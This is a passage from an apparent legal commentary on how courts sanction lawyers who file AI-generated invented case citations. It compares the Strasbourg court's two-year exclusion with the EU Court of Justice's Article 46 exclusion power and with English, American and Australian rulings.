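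If the Court next caught a lawyer who had forged one client's signature, it would be natural to expect an exclusion longer than two years but not permanent, which could mean three years or fifteen. The two orders are also little help in predicting the outcome for a lawyer who invents two citations and confesses the same day. A year might be too long, or the Court might not exclude the lawyer at all.

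The 2018 ban is also a doubtful upper limit for comparison, because the Court imposed it under a different rule. A President applying Rule 44D to the same facts might choose an indefinite exclusion, which leaves return possible.

The comparison is even harder because the European Court of Human Rights can end either kind of exclusion early through restoration. An indefinite exclusion, though heavier on paper, could therefore turn out to be shorter. A lawyer excluded indefinitely might return after ten months, while one excluded for two years who never asks for restoration stays out for the full term.

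A lawyer excluded for a fixed period can return when it ends without having to show that anything has changed. The Romanian lawyer could come back in 2028 with the same habits, since the Court announced no condition such as training. A lawyer excluded indefinitely has to persuade the President before returning, and may never succeed. Indefinite exclusion therefore gives the Court more protection but sets no limit on the lawyer's loss.

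Early restoration also helps a lawyer less when the exclusion is short. If the necessary consultations took eight months, a request made after a year would shorten a two-year exclusion by only four months.

### The EU Court of Justice

The Court of Justice of the European Union, which sits in Luxembourg and interprets EU law, has its own exclusion power under Article 46 of its Rules of Procedure. This power covers lawyers, advisers and, unlike the Strasbourg power of removal, the agents who represent governments.

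Article 46 gives three grounds for exclusion: conduct incompatible with the dignity of the Court, conduct incompatible with the proper administration of justice, and use of procedural rights for something other than their intended purpose. An advocate who uses a hearing to advertise a political campaign might come under the third. Unchecked AI citations fit the second most easily, and the Strasbourg Chamber used similar words when it found "prejudice to the administration of justice".

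The Court of Justice must first tell the person about its concerns. If it also writes to the authority that supervises the person, it must send the person a copy of the letter. It can then exclude the person by a reasoned order, after hearing the person and the Advocate General, the member of the Court who gives an independent opinion on cases. The order takes effect immediately, and the Court can later rescind it.

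Article 46 sets no "exceptional circumstances" threshold, so in that respect it is easier to use than Rule 44D. But it only allows exclusion "from the proceedings", which is closer to removal than to exclusion under the Strasbourg rules. It provides no general ban for one year, two years or life. If the Romanian lawyer had filed the same observations in Luxembourg, the judges could have taken her off that case, but she could still have appeared in later ones.

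The EU rule also protects the client better. When the Court of Justice excludes a lawyer, it must suspend the proceedings for long enough to let the party appoint another, whereas Rule 44D contains no similar safeguard.

### What have other courts done about invented citations?

Few courts have responded by barring a lawyer from all their cases. Courts more often order the lawyer to pay money, strike out the document or refer the matter to a regulator.

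The best-known English ruling is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, which the High Court decided on 6 June 2025 together with *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*. In *Ayinde*, a trainee barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a homelessness claim. Her side had described the mistakes as cosmetic, much as the Romanian lawyer spoke of "inaccuracies". A judge had earlier ordered the barrister and the law centre instructing her to pay £2,000 each towards the other side's costs.

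The High Court did not accept the barrister's explanation of where the cases came from. It concluded that her conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings, which can lead to prison, but decided not to start them, partly because she was so junior and there were questions about her supervision. It referred her and the solicitor to their regulators.

In *Al-Haroun*, a solicitor had relied on research by his client, who had used AI. Of 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist. The High Court referred him to his regulator too. Neither ruling stopped anyone from appearing before the High Court.

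The problem continued after *Ayinde*, even at large firms. SCC Online's *Verify Before You File* describes a 2026 High Court ruling involving the law firm Pinsent Masons. The judge had asked the firm what power the court had to make a particular order in a liquidation. There was no evidence that the associate who prepared the answer had checked its AI-generated references. The court found an apparent breach of the duties not to mislead the court and not to waste its time, and left any penalty to the Solicitors Regulation Authority.

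American courts are more willing to impose financial penalties. In April 2026, according to Charlotin, a federal court in Pennsylvania ordered a lawyer to pay 5,000 dollars and take extra training for citing one invented case and misrepresenting another. Training is sensible because it addresses the cause of the error, but the two-year exclusion from Strasbourg apparently included no similar requirement. Charlotin also reports that a Florida appeal court referred a lawyer to the bar in December 2025 for the same combination of errors.

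Justinian reports that the judge in the Australian case *JNE24* referred a lawyer to the regulator in August 2025 after the court could not identify four citations. He had first ordered a sworn statement explaining how the lawyer had produced the submissions. A similar statement could have helped in the Romanian case, where the Chamber had to infer how little the lawyer had checked.

Practice elsewhere in Europe seems less settled. Morgan Lewis' *The Risks of Hallucinations and Misuse of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reported that French courts had imposed no sanctions by March 2026. Mondaq's *Austrian Supreme Court Gives AI Generated Appeal Short Shrift* describes a case in which the Austrian Supreme Court pointed to bar rules that allow discipline even for negligent inaccuracies. That at least supports the Strasbourg Chamber's view that a lawyer can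 breach professional duties without meaning to deceive.

### Losing a court or losing a licence

Suspensions are less common than costs orders and referrals. Two early American examples show how different they can be.

In November 2023 Colorado's disciplinary judge suspended the lawyer Zachariah Crabill for a year and a day. He had to serve 90 days, and would serve the rest only if he failed to complete probation. Crabill had filed a motion citing cases invented by ChatGPT, realised before the hearing that they were false, and said nothing. When the judge asked about them, he blamed an intern. During the suspension he could not practise law in Colorado at all, so it affected his divorce clients as well as his court work.

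In March 2024 the federal court for the Middle District of Florida suspended another lawyer, Thomas Neusom, from practising before it for a year, after he cited invented cases and broke other rules. This is the closer parallel to Rule 44D, because the court controlled access to its own cases and left his state licence to the state authorities. The Romanian lawyer's exclusion is twice as long, and the Court reported misconduct in only one document. But a Florida litigator may need to use the local federal court every week, while most lawyers in Iași could probably go two years without filing anything in Strasbourg.

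A regulator can also restrict a lawyer's licence without suspending it. In August 2025 the Victorian Legal Services Board, in Australia, barred a solicitor from running his own practice or handling clients' money, and required him to work under supervision for two years, after he gave a family court a list of non-existent cases produced by legal software. The Romanian lawyer is excluded from one court, also for two years, and as far as is publicly known, nobody has to check what she files in other courts.

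Which penalty is lighter depends on the lawyer's practice. A lawyer who takes only Strasbourg cases would much prefer two years of supervision, but one with an ordinary local practice would probably choose the exclusion, because it wouldn't affect the firm, the clients' money or the daily work.

Comparing the two-year exclusion with a suspension from practice by length alone is misleading, because losing a licence for 90 days can harm a lawyer more than being excluded from the Strasbourg court for two years.
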